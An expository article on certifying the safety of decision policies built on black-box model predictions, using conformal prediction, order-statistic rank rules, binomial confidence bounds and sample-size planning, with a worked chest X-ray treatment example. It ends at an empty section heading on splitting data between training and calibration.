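# Certifying the safety of decisions based on black-box predictions with a finite held-out sample

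## The decision problem and what a certificate promises

A safety certificate for a decision rule is a statistical guarantee that outcomes under the rule will be at least as good as a stated level in all but a small share of cases. Such guarantees are useful when people act on predictions from a machine learning model whose workings they cannot check, such as when a hospital chooses treatments based on a neural network's reading of chest X-rays. Ignoring the model is usually safe but wasteful. Trusting it fully gives good results on average but also some very bad ones, and without a certificate there is no known limit on how many.

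Most of the methods come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of possible outcomes with a known error rate. It builds on papers on tolerance limits by Wilks, Wald and Tukey from the 1940s, and Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the modern form in 1999. A set of possible outcomes, such as two possible diagnoses, does not determine what to do. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) links such sets to actions, and later work has largely kept its formulation of the problem.

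### The set-up and a running example

In each case, the decision maker sees an observation x and picks an action a from a fixed list before learning the outcome y. A utility function u(a, y) assigns a number to how good action a is when the outcome is y, and a decision policy a(x) picks the action from the observation alone. Capital letters X and Y denote the observation and outcome as random variables.

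The decision maker also has a predictor and a calibration set. For each x, the predictor outputs a probability f_x(y) for every possible outcome y. The decision maker treats it as a black box, using its outputs without assuming that they are accurate. The calibration set contains n cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the predictor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, take n to be about 500 in their opening example. They want fresh cases because a model's probabilities may be badly overfit to its training data.

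For a concrete case, take the chest X-ray experiment of Kiyani and colleagues. The observation is an X-ray image from a public COVID-19 database, the predictor is an image-recognition network that they retrained on 70% of the images, and another 10% serve as the calibration set. There are four possible conditions and four actions, with these utilities:

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
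|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The numbers in the table have no clinical authority. ChatGPT helped draw it up as a proof of concept, and a real hospital would need to weigh the interests involved more carefully. Every guarantee below is about utility as defined by whichever table is used, so the meaning of a certified floor of 4 depends on what a 4 means in that table.

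### Average utility against guaranteed utility

Suppose that one patient's probabilities are 0.80 for normal, 0.05 for pneumonia, 0.10 for COVID-19 and 0.05 for lung opacity, and assume for the moment that they are correct. The usual advice is to maximise expected utility, the average of u(a, y) weighted by these probabilities. Taking no action has an expected utility of 0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.05. Additional testing has an expected utility of 4.85, so the patient goes home.

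A risk-averse decision maker instead wants a level of utility that the patient will reach with high probability. The failure rate α is the largest share of cases in which the result may fall short of that level. The value at risk of an action, a term from finance, is the largest ν for which the probability of u(a, Y) ≥ ν is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, taking no action has a value at risk of 0, because it reaches 10 with probability 0.80 and at least 1 with probability 0.85, both below the required 0.9. Testing has a value at risk of at least 4, because it yields at least 4 whatever the patient has.

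| Action | Expected utility | Value at risk, α = 0.1 | Value at risk, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 8.05 | 0 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 2.60 | 2 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2.95 | 2 | 2 |
| Additional testing | 4.85 | 4 | 4 |

So at α = 0.1 the two aims lead to different actions. If the three illnesses keep their relative odds, maximising expected utility means sending the patient home when the probability of a normal X-ray is at least about 57%, and testing otherwise. Maximising value at risk raises that threshold to 90%.

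The last column shows an oddity of value at risk. Once α is 0.25, the fifth of such patients who are ill and untreated fall within the allowance, so taking no action jumps from the worst score to the best. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that, in general, value at risk limits how often failures occur but not how severe they are. The usual remedy is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst α share of cases. An advantage of value at risk is that the choice for a single patient depends only on the order of the entries in the table, which helps somewhat when the entries are rough guesses. Changing the 4 for testing a healthy patient to a 5 moves the 57% threshold but not the 90% threshold.

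### What calibrated forecasts are good for

The discussion so far assumed that the probabilities are correct. For the first aim, maximising average utility, a weaker property called calibration is enough. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same forecast, outcomes occur with the forecast frequencies. For example, of the patients whose X-rays yield the four probabilities above, 80% are normal, 5% have pneumonia, and so on. The best response is the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast. If the forecast is calibrated, always choosing the best response gives the highest average utility of any policy that uses only the forecast.

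A policy that uses only the forecast must treat all patients with the same forecast alike. By calibration, the true mix of conditions among these patients matches the forecast, so the average utility of any action in the group equals its expected utility under the forecast. Best response picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it is optimal among such policies in each group and hence overall. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives an everyday example. For someone whose utilities make a 25% chance of rain the break-even point, carrying an umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast exceeds 25% gives the highest total utility of any threshold rule. Someone with different utilities can use the same forecasts with a different threshold.

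The argument does not need full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that best response remains the best choice against the worst case under "decision calibration". This condition requires only that forecasts be right on average within each group of cases with the same best response.

This result has two limitations. First, a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. A model that ignores the X-ray and always outputs the overall frequency of each condition is perfectly calibrated, as Simeone points out, but best response to it gives everybody the same treatment. Second, the result concerns averages, which can hide poor decisions for some patients. When Kiyani and colleagues applied best response to a calibrated version of their X-ray model, it had the highest average utility of all the methods they compared, but it assigned no action to over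 60% of the COVID-19 cases, for a utility of 0 each time.

The decision maker has a black-box predictor with no guarantee that its probabilities are calibrated. Checking full calibration requires grouping cases by their entire vector of predicted probabilities, which Simeone calls impractical beyond a few dimensions.

### The safety condition

The guarantee that replaces all this is a condition on a policy a(x) together with a floor ν(x), announced before the outcome is known:

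P[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

Kiyani and colleagues call a ν that satisfies this condition a utility certificate. The aim is to choose the policy and the certificate together to maximize the average floor, E[ν(X)].

In the simplest kind of certificate, the floor ν is the same for all cases, as in "at least 4 for 90% of patients." The highest such floor for a given policy is the value at risk of its utility over the whole population. A floor that varies with x can be higher for some cases. Suppose half of all patients have X-rays so clear that 97% of them are healthy, while only half of the others are. The policy sends the clear half home and tests the rest. With α = 0.1, the best single floor is 4, because a quarter of all patients are healthy people who get tested, for a utility of 4. Without changing anyone's treatment, the hospital can instead give the clear half a floor of 10 and the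 others a floor of 4. This fails for 3% of the clear half, or 1.5% of all patients, which is well within the 10% allowed, and it raises the average floor to 7.

The condition averages over X, so it does not guarantee safety for each patient individually. Ideally the probability would be at least 1 − α for each x separately, as in the calculation for the single patient, but that requires the true probabilities of the outcomes given x, which a finite sample does not supply. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use the average version. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that a policy may look safe across all patients while surgery, the riskiest thing it recommends, fails far more often than α, because safer decisions elsewhere lower the average failure rate.

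The condition also assumes that the action does not affect y. This is reasonable for a diagnosis that is already a fact when the X-ray is taken. If treatment changes the outcome, Y must be replaced by Y(a(X)), the outcome under the chosen action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) rewrites the condition this way.

### What "distribution-free" assumes

Guarantees of this type are distribution-free, which means they hold for any distribution of X and Y. They don't require the model to be accurate, and they don't rely on large-sample approximations. They do require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, that is, their joint distribution must stay the same under every reordering.

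Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an exchangeable example that is neither. Two yes-or-no variables take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. The variables are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. An infinite exchangeable sequence, however, behaves like independent draws from a single distribution that was itself chosen at random beforehand. This is a theorem of de Finetti, restated in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026).

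Exchangeability means that all orders of the n calibration cases and the new case are equally likely. If we give each case a number, such as the utility that a fixed policy earns on it, the new case is no more likely than any calibration case to have the lowest number. With 99 calibration cases, the chance that a new patient does strictly worse than all of them is at most 1 in 100. This bound follows from counting alone, so it holds regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

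The exchangeability assumption places few restrictions on the distribution of the data, but it requires the calibration cases and the new cases to come from the same source. If the hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a new scanner, or an epidemic arrives, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if calibration cases leak into training, since the model would then do better on them than on new patients.

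### Two readings of the probability

The P in the safety condition is ambiguous when ν or the policy depends on the calibration set, because both the calibration set and the new case are drawn at random. A different sample of patients would have given a different certificate.

A marginal guarantee averages over both the held-out sample and the new case. If many hospitals each collect their own n cases, compute a certificate and apply it to one new patient, at most a share α of those patients fall below their floor. Some hospitals may draw an unlucky sample and have a true failure rate well above α, provided that lower rates at other hospitals offset it.

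A high-confidence guarantee is about the certificate that one hospital has. Given the hospital's calibration set D, this certificate has a true failure rate over all future patients, P[u(a(X), Y) < ν(X) | D], and the guarantee is that this rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, no more than about one hospital in twenty would get a certificate that fails for more than 10% of its patients. A hospital that calibrates once and relies on the result for years will probably care more about this guarantee.

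A high-confidence guarantee implies a marginal one at α + δ, since the failure rate is at most α except on a share δ of calibration sets, where it is at most 1. A marginal guarantee implies little about the failure rate for a particular calibration set. At 10%, it allows a true failure rate of 20% for as many as half of all calibration sets. The failure rate is usually much better controlled than that. For standard conformal prediction sets with independent cases, n = 1000 and α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates find that the sets typically contain between 88% and 92% of future outcomes.

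That figure depends on the cases being independent. The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the high-confidence one needs more. Suppose we shuffle 100 patient files, exactly 10 of which belong to patients who would fall below a fixed floor, and use the first 99 as the calibration set and the last as the new patient. The files are exchangeable and the new patient fails with probability 10%, so the marginal guarantee holds at α = 0.1. But the first 99 files determine the outcome for the last. Given those files, the failure rate is 0 if they include all 10 bad ones and 1 if they include only 9, and the second case occurs one time in ten. The probabilities are the same with 10,000 files, 1,000 of them bad. A larger sample helps only when the cases are independent, because then the sample frequencies approach the true ones.

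### Validity is cheap

An easy way to satisfy the condition is to set ν(x) = 0 for every patient. No entry in the X-ray table is below 0, so this certificate never fails, whatever the policy, predictor or distribution, and it needs no calibration set. Conformal prediction has the same loophole. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that a prediction set containing every possible outcome has perfect coverage and the greatest possible length.

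In the X-ray example, one can guarantee more than 0 without any data, because ordering additional testing for everyone gives a utility of at least 4 for every condition in the table. This choice follows the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case. The predictor and the held-out cases improve the guarantee only if the certificate is above 4.

Even the average floor can be manipulated. A policy could test everyone, announce a floor of 4 for nine patients in ten, and announce 10 for the remaining tenth, chosen by the last digit of their file number. The certificate fails for at most 10% of patients, so it is valid at α = 0.1, and its average rises from 4 to 4.6 although nobody is better off. Without a cap, the floor announced for that tenth could be a million, which is why Kiyani and colleagues require that ν(x) never exceed the highest utility in the table. The cap limits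 the manipulation but does not prevent it, so a small gain in the average certificate is weak evidence of better decisions, and it makes sense to look at the utilities that patients actually receive as well.

Apart from such tricks, the height of the floor depends on how well the predictor tells cases apart. If its output is noise, the policy cannot distinguish healthy patients from sick ones. A policy that treats everybody alike and must handle any mix of illnesses then cannot guarantee a single floor above 4 at α = 0.1, as long as between 10% and 90% of patients are healthy. If the predictor picks out a large group of patients who are almost all healthy, the hospital can send them home and announce a floor of 10 for each.

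## Certifying a policy that is already fixed

The simplest case is a hospital that has already chosen its policy and wants to know what floor it can promise. It runs the policy on the held-out patients, whose conditions it knows, and sees what they would have received:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, find the action that the policy picks and look up its utility, U_i = u(a(X_i), Y_i).
2. Sort the n utilities from lowest to highest.
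3. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number.
4. Announce the k-th lowest utility as the floor ν for every new patient.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new patient's utility falls below ν with marginal probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α. When α(n + 1) is less than 1, the sample is so small that k is 0, and the hospital can promise only the lowest entry in the table.

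### An example with 99 patients

Let n = 99 and α = 0.05, so that k = 5. The policy sends a patient home if the network gives a probability of at least 57% for a normal X-ray, and orders additional testing otherwise. Here are some invented results, using the utilities from the X-ray table:

| Action | True condition | Patients | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | COVID-19 | 1 | 0 |
| No action | Lung opacity | 1 | 1 |
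| Additional testing | Normal | 2 | 4 |
| Additional testing | Pneumonia | 6 | 7 |
| Additional testing | COVID-19 | 12 | 8 |
| Additional testing | Lung opacity | 17 | 10 |
| No action | Normal | 60 | 10 |

The sorted list begins 0, 1, 4, 4, 7, so the certificate is 7. This is higher than the floor of 4 that the hospital could guarantee without any data by testing everyone. The policy's average utility over the 99 patients is also higher, at 9.3 compared with 5.8 for testing all of them.

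Changing the decision for one patient can move the floor a lot. If the policy had tested one more healthy patient instead of sending them home, the fifth-lowest utility would be 4. A more cautious policy can have a lower floor. Raising the threshold to 90% might catch both of the sick patients who went home, but if it also sent five or more healthy patients for testing, the floor would drop to 4.

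### Why the rule works

Among the n calibration utilities and the new patient's utility, a value counts as low if at least n + 1 − k of the others are strictly higher. The new patient's utility is below the floor exactly when it is low, because the sorted calibration list has n + 1 − k values from the floor upward.

At most k of the n + 1 values can be low, because at least n + 1 − k values lie above the highest low value and none of those is low.

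Now suppose we know the n + 1 utilities but not which one belongs to the new patient. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to have any of them, so the chance of a low utility is at most k/(n + 1). This holds for every possible list of utilities, so it also holds on average, which completes the proof. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument to bound the average of more general losses. Its method reduces to the rank rule when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

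The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new patient, whose utility is unknown. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the floor is the fifth-lowest utility. The sixth-lowest is too high: at least 95 of the calibration cases reach it, but a new patient can fall below it with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains the correction by assuming the worst about the unknown case. In terms of utility, the hospital adds an imaginary patient who does worse than everybody else and allows at most 5% of the 101 values to lie below the floor. Five values can therefore lie below it, the imaginary one and four real ones, which makes the floor the fifth-lowest real utility.

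If all the utilities differ, exactly k values are low and the failure probability is exactly k/(n + 1). Ties are unavoidable in the X-ray example because the table has only a few distinct entries, and they make the rule more cautious because a patient who ties with the floor has met it. If the policy tests everyone and at least five of the calibration patients are healthy, the fifth-lowest utility is 4 and the certificate never fails. The promise must therefore be "at least 4", since a promise of "more than 4" would fail for every healthy patient.

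Angelopoulos and Bates note that adding a little random noise breaks ties and brings the error rate of a prediction set close to α. Here, its only effect would be to count some patients as failures even though they received exactly the promised utility.

### A floor set in advance

Sometimes the floor comes first. A hospital might require a utility of at least 4 for 95% of its patients and want to know whether the policy delivers it. It then counts the calibration cases below 4. Call this number F. If the cases are independent draws, F has a binomial distribution with n trials and an unknown failure rate p. The hospital computes an upper bound on that rate:

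p⁺ = the largest p for which P[Bin(n, p) ≤ F] ≥ δ.

The procedure certifies the policy if p⁺ ≤ α, where p⁺ is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the policy's failure rate. The bound falls below the true failure rate only if the sample contains so few failures that the true rate would produce that few or fewer with probability less than δ. This happens for at most a share δ of calibration sets, so the guarantee is a high-confidence one. The bound is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation.

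In the example, two of the 99 patients have a utility below 4. The observed failure rate is 2.0%, but with δ = 0.05 the upper bound is 6.2%, so the hospital cannot certify the policy at α = 0.05. With one failure, the bound would have been 4.7% and the policy would have passed.

So the same 99 patients support a floor of 7 in the marginal sense, but not even a floor of 4 with 95% confidence. The rank rule controls the failure rate only on average over calibration sets, so with 99 independent cases and α = 0.05, up to 44% of hospitals that use it could have a true failure rate above 5%. Larger samples shrink the gap between the two guarantees, as the next section describes.

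A hospital can also derive a high-confidence floor from the data. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) states the classical rule: announce the k-th lowest value, where k is now the largest whole number with P[Bin(n, α) ≥ k] ≥ 1 − δ. For 99 cases and α = δ = 0.05, this gives k = 2, so the floor in the example is 1. The rule is somewhat conservative because k must be a whole number, and the actual confidence here is 96% rather than 95%.

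The hospital can search all possible floors without weakening the guarantee because a higher floor fails at least as often as a lower one. The announced floor is too high only if it exceeds the policy's true value at risk, which requires fewer than k calibration cases to lie at or below that value. The binomial formula bounds the chance of this single event.

The cases must be independent, but they need not all have the same chance of failure. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for test cases drawn in equal numbers from several sources (five in its experiments), each with a different failure probability. A hospital could likewise take equal numbers of patients from each of its clinics. It would then certify the average failure rate across clinics, so one clinic could still be much worse than the others.

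### Why the predictor does not matter

Both arguments need only one number per patient, the utility computed using the network, the policy and the utility table. They do not depend on how the predictor works. If the network, policy and table do not depend on the calibration cases, exchangeable patients have exchangeable utilities. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, similarly use the sorted losses of a black-box predictor to derive high-confidence bounds on its value at risk and several other measures.

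A useless predictor lowers the certified floor but does not invalidate it. If the policy sent home a random half of the 99 patients, nine or ten of the 19 with pneumonia or COVID-19 would probably get a utility of 0, and the floor would be 0 too.

The proof works for any number attached to each case, so the floor can vary between patients. The hospital sets a provisional floor g(x) in advance, say 10 for patients it sends home and 7 for those it tests. It then sorts the differences U_i − g(X_i), takes the k-th lowest, d, and announces ν(x) = g(x) + d. In the example, the five lowest differences are −10, −9, −3, −3 and 0, so d = 0 and the provisional floors stay the same. The average floor rises from 7 to 8.9 without changing anyone's treatment.

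The provisional floor can come from a model. *LOCUS* (2026) fits a model of a predictor's losses on part of the calibration data and corrects it on the rest. This gives a bound on the loss that varies from case to case, with a marginal guarantee that holds even if the model of the losses is wrong.

The rank rule goes back to industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of that field, had asked how to make guarantees about mass-produced lots. In 1941 Samuel Wilks answered with tolerance limits, which are read off the sorted measurements of a sample. Wilks assumed a continuous distribution, so ties had probability zero. Scheffé and Tukey removed that assumption for these limits in 1945.

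Split conformal prediction, the most common form of conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and uses separate data for training and calibration. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) interprets it as applying Wilks's method, after training, to scores that measure how well each outcome fits the model. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) develops this connection further. For a fixed policy, the score is the utility, so the certificate is a one-sided tolerance limit on utility.

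### What voids the guarantee

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes its certificate as "distribution-free but not assumption-free", which is also true of the certificate here. One way to check the assumptions is to ask whether swapping the new patient with one of the calibration patients could have changed the model or the policy. If so, the proof does not apply.

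**Calibration cases used in training.** Suppose the hospital calibrates on 99 patients from the network's training set. A large network can memorise its training images, so the policy might make no mistakes on these patients and never earn less than 7. With no failures in 99 cases, the binomial bound is 3.0%, however badly the policy does on patients the network has not seen. The same problem arises, though usually to a lesser degree, when the calibration cases are used for smaller adjustments, such as deciding when to stop training or setting the 57% threshold.

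The training and calibration data can come from randomly dividing one exchangeable pool, and need not be independent of each other. Full conformal prediction avoids the division by training on the new case too, which treats it the same way as the other cases. Because the new outcome is unknown, this method requires retraining the model for every possible outcome of every new patient, which is impossible for a hospital that can see only the predictor's outputs.

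On fresh data, this error shows up as a drop in the network's accuracy. Utility falls for nearly every policy that relies on the network, including untuned ones.

**A policy or floor chosen after seeing the data.** The rank rule picks its floor from the data, and the proof accounts for this as long as the hospital fixes the rule and α beforehand. The proof does not cover a hospital that tries several policies and reports the best, or one that raises α from 0.05 to 0.06 after seeing that the sixth-lowest utility would give a higher floor. It also does not cover lowering the provisional floor g(x) for X-rays that resemble the failures.

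Suppose the hospital tests twenty policies on the same 99 cases, and each policy fails for slightly more than 10% of patients. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a policy passes if it has four failures or fewer. Each policy has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the results were independent across policies, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A later section covers corrections for testing multiple policies.

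The resulting optimism can be large. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded data. Its method selects training data and certifies that the selection meets a safety specification. The average probability that a selection violated the specification was estimated at 0.04 from the calibration sample, but the realised figure was 0.43. The estimate was too low because the method tends to issue certificates when the sample happens to look safer than the data it came from.

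The selected policy does worse on fresh data than it did in calibration, but the network is as accurate as before, and a policy fixed in advance does about equally well on both sets. This pattern distinguishes the effect of selecting a policy on the calibration cases from the effect of training the network on them.

Suppose the 99 calibration images come from nine patients with eleven images each, and the new image is of a tenth patient. The images are not exchangeable, because swapping the new image with one of the others would break up a group of eleven. In the extreme case, all images of a patient have the same utility, so the five lowest utilities all belong to one patient. If no two patients have the same utility, the new image has a 1 in 10 chance of a lower utility than any of the calibration images, twice the guaranteed limit of 5%.

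The binomial bound can also be too low, because it counts every image as independent evidence. With 33 patients, three identical images each and no failures, the bound is 3.0% if computed from the 99 images and 8.7% if computed from the 33 patients.

The hospital can fix this by treating each patient as one case. It can pick one image per patient at random, or use the lowest utility among each patient's images, which gives a floor that covers all of a new patient's images at once. It should also split the data by patient when setting aside the calibration set. Otherwise, images of the same person may end up in both training and calibration, and the network may do better on people it has already seen.

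When data are clustered, failures on fresh data come in groups, with several from the same patient. The failure rate also varies more between batches of images than it would under a binomial distribution.

### Checking a certificate on fresh data

A failure rate somewhat above α on fresh data does not prove there was an error, because a valid marginal certificate allows some calibration sets to give failure rates above α. Large excesses are rare, though. With 99 independent cases and α = 0.05, at most 2.5% of calibration sets lead the rank rule to a floor with a true failure rate above 10%. If 15% of several hundred fresh patients fall below the floor, an error is a more likely explanation than an unlucky calibration set.

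The hospital can compare the calibration patients with the fresh patients using a permutation test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as a general test of exchangeability. It computes the difference in average utility between the two groups, then shuffles patients between them many times and recomputes the difference each time. If m of M shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + M). When patients have several images, the hospital should keep each patient's images together when shuffling. A small p-value does not identify the cause of the difference, which could also be a change in the patient population.

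Another common check is to pool all the cases, divide them at random into calibration and test sets many times, and average the failure rates. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a version of this for finding mistakes in an implementation. The check cannot detect the errors above, because random division makes any pool of cases exchangeable, even one that contains many training images or repeated patients.

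## Choosing the size of the held-out sample

Each calibration case takes up a radiologist's time or an image that could have helped train the network, so a hospital will want to know how much extra cases help. For a single fixed policy, the benefit depends on the guarantee. Under the marginal guarantee, once the sample passes a small minimum, more cases bring the true failure rate closer to α but barely change the average floor. Under the high-confidence guarantee, they also raise the floor.

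### The smallest sample that certifies anything

Under the rank rule, the certificate is trivial when the number of held-out cases, n, is below 1/α − 1, because k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ is then 0. The minimum is 9 cases at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. With only 18 cases at α = 0.05, a new patient can have a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of doing worse than all of them. This is more than the allowed 5%, so even the lowest calibration utility is too high to certify.

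In small samples, rounding leaves part of the allowed failure probability unused. With 38 cases and α = 0.05, k is still 1, and the failure probability is at most 1/39, or 2.6%. One more case raises k to 2 and the bound to 5%. A hospital that can collect only a few dozen cases should therefore aim for 19, 39 or 59.

### How the true failure rate varies between samples

Suppose the cases are independent and utility has a continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Let G(u) be the share of all patients whose utility is at most u. A floor of ν then has a true failure rate of G(ν).

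Now replace each calibration utility U_i with G(U_i). These n numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of utility, and they have the same order as the utilities. So the true failure rate of the announced floor is the k-th lowest of n uniform random numbers. It exceeds a level t when at most k − 1 of those numbers are t or lower, which gives

P[true failure rate > t] = P[Bin(n, t) ≤ k − 1].

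This formula means that the true failure rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution and the true success rate follows Beta(n + 1 − k, k). The failure rate has a mean of k/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of roughly √(α(1 − α)/n).

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the same distribution without assuming independence, by adding new patients one at a time. The first new patient falls below the floor with probability k/(n + 1). The second does so with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) if the first did, and k/(n + 2) if not. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the long-run share of failures then has the Beta distribution above. The earlier pool of 100 shuffled files is not a counterexample, because it is finite.

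For n = 500 and α = 0.05, k is 25. The failure rate averages 4.99%, as intended, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The probability that the true rate exceeds 5% is P[Bin(500, 0.05) ≤ 24], or 47%, so nearly half of the hospitals that follow the rule correctly get a certificate that fails more often than the stated 5%.

Most hospitals whose true failure rate exceeds 5% exceed it only slightly. With 500 cases, only one hospital in twenty has a true failure rate above 6.7%. Hulsman gives the corresponding figures as 8.9% with 100 cases and 6.2% with 1,000. A hospital that already has a marginal certificate can use these figures to restate it. For example, a 5% floor from 500 cases is also a 6.7% floor with 95% confidence.

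### Trading rank for confidence

To keep the failure rate at α or below with confidence 1 − δ, the hospital must pick a lower rank. Setting t = α in the formula gives the classical tolerance limit from the previous section, written in terms of the opposite event: use the largest k for which

P[Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1] ≤ δ.

For n = 500 and α = δ = 0.05, this lowers k from 25 to 17, so the floor is the 17th-lowest utility instead of the 25th-lowest. On average, the floor fails for 17/501 of patients, or 3.4%. The general argument that a high-confidence guarantee implies a marginal one at α + δ would only show that this rate is at most 10%.

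The lowest available rank is k = 1, for which the condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. This means that the chance of n patients including nobody from the worst α share must be at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the minimum sample size is about 3/α, which is 59 patients for α = 0.05 and 299 for α = 0.01 when calculated exactly.

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional cases than lowering the failure rate α. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence at α = 0.05 raises the minimum sample from 59 cases to 135. Keeping 95% confidence but lowering α to 0.001 raises it to 2,995.

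The table gives the largest valid k for δ = 0.05, with k/n in brackets.

| n | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (5.0%) | 2 (2.0%) | none |
| 500 | 39 (7.8%) | 17 (3.4%) | 2 (0.40%) |
| 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) | 39 (3.9%) | 5 (0.50%) |
| 10,000 | 951 (9.5%) | 464 (4.6%) | 84 (0.84%) |
| 100,000 | 9,844 (9.8%) | 4,887 (4.9%) | 949 (0.95%) |

Except for the row for 500, these values follow from Hulsman's tables. The tables list k − 1, and an entry of 0 can mean either that k is 1 or that no k works, so anyone using them should check the minimum sample size first.

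The safety margin, which is the gap between k/n and α, is close to 1.64 × √(α(1 − α)/n). At α = 0.05 it is 3.0 percentage points with 100 cases, 1.1 with 1,000 and 0.36 with 10,000, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to roughly a tenth.

The margin as a fraction of α depends mainly on nα, the expected number of patients in the worst α share of the sample. A stricter failure rate requires a larger sample because informative cases are rarer. Raising k/n to 90% of α takes about 5,000 cases at α = 0.05 and about 27,000 at α = 0.01.

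The choice of bound also affects the required sample size. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* proves the high-confidence guarantee both with the binomial formula and with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far averages stray from their expected values. The Hoeffding version subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α before applying the rank rule. For α = δ = 0.05, the result is negative until n reaches about 600, so a hospital with 500 cases could certify nothing. With 1,000 cases, it gives k = 11, while the binomial version gives k = 39. The Hoeffding formula is convenient for rough planning, but there is no reason to use it for the certificate itself.

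Software can solve the Beta law for n directly. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which predicts the states a system can reach, computes its calibration size this way, using the inverse of the Beta distribution function.

### What the margin costs in utility

A lower rank reduces utility because it lowers the floor from the α quantile of utility to roughly the k/n quantile. For a continuous distribution, the drop is about the safety margin divided by the density of utility near the floor. If utilities follow a bell curve and α = δ = 0.05, the typical loss is 0.41 standard deviations with 100 cases, 0.18 with 500 and 0.04 with 10,000. A long tail of bad outcomes makes the loss larger because the density there is low, so each step down in rank covers a wider range of utilities.

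Utilities in the X-ray table take only a few values, so the floor moves in jumps. Suppose that, across all patients, the hospital's policy gives a utility of 0 to 1%, 1 to 1%, 4 to 2%, 7 to 6%, 8 to 12% and 10 to 78%. Then 4% of patients fall below 7 and 10% fall below 8, so the true value at risk at α = 0.05 is 7. The hospital doesn't know these shares. Its chances of certifying each level with 95% confidence are:

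| n | k | Floor of at least 4 | Floor of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 30% | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 40% | 9% |
| 500 | 17 | 97% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 39 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 84 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 225 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The minimum of 59 cases is a poor choice here, because the floor is then the utility of the worst patient in the sample, which is 0 in 45% of samples. With 500 cases the hospital will almost surely certify a floor of 4, and with 5,000 it will probably certify 7. More data beyond that would barely help, because a floor of 8 would fail for 10% of patients regardless of the sample size.

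Extra cases can lower the floor. At α = δ = 0.05, k stays at 1 from 59 to 92 cases and rises to 2 at 93. While k is 1, the floor is the worst outcome in the sample, and the worst of 92 patients does no better on average than the worst of 59, and often does worse. The extra cases raise the confidence from 95% to 99%, but a hospital that needs only 95% should plan for 59 or 93 cases rather than a number in between.

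Whoever certifies the decisions must fix the size of the held-out sample in advance. If they find the floor too low, collect another 200 cases and apply the same rule again, they get an extra chance at a lucky sample, and the confidence is no longer 1 − δ. Using a separate pilot sample to choose the size avoids this problem.

Ties also make the marginal guarantee safer. Hulsman proves that with ties the true success rate is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be under the Beta distribution. In this population, the marginal rule with 500 cases has k = 25 and gives a floor of 7 in about 85% of samples and a floor of 4 in nearly all the others. The true failure rate is 4% with a floor of 7 and 2% with a floor of 4, so it almost never exceeds 5%. With continuous utilities, it would exceed 5% in 47% of samples.

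The hospital cannot count on this protection, because it depends on where the jumps lie. If 6% of patients, rather than 4%, fell below 7, about 15% of samples would lead to a floor of 7, which would fail too often.

### Dividing data between training and calibration

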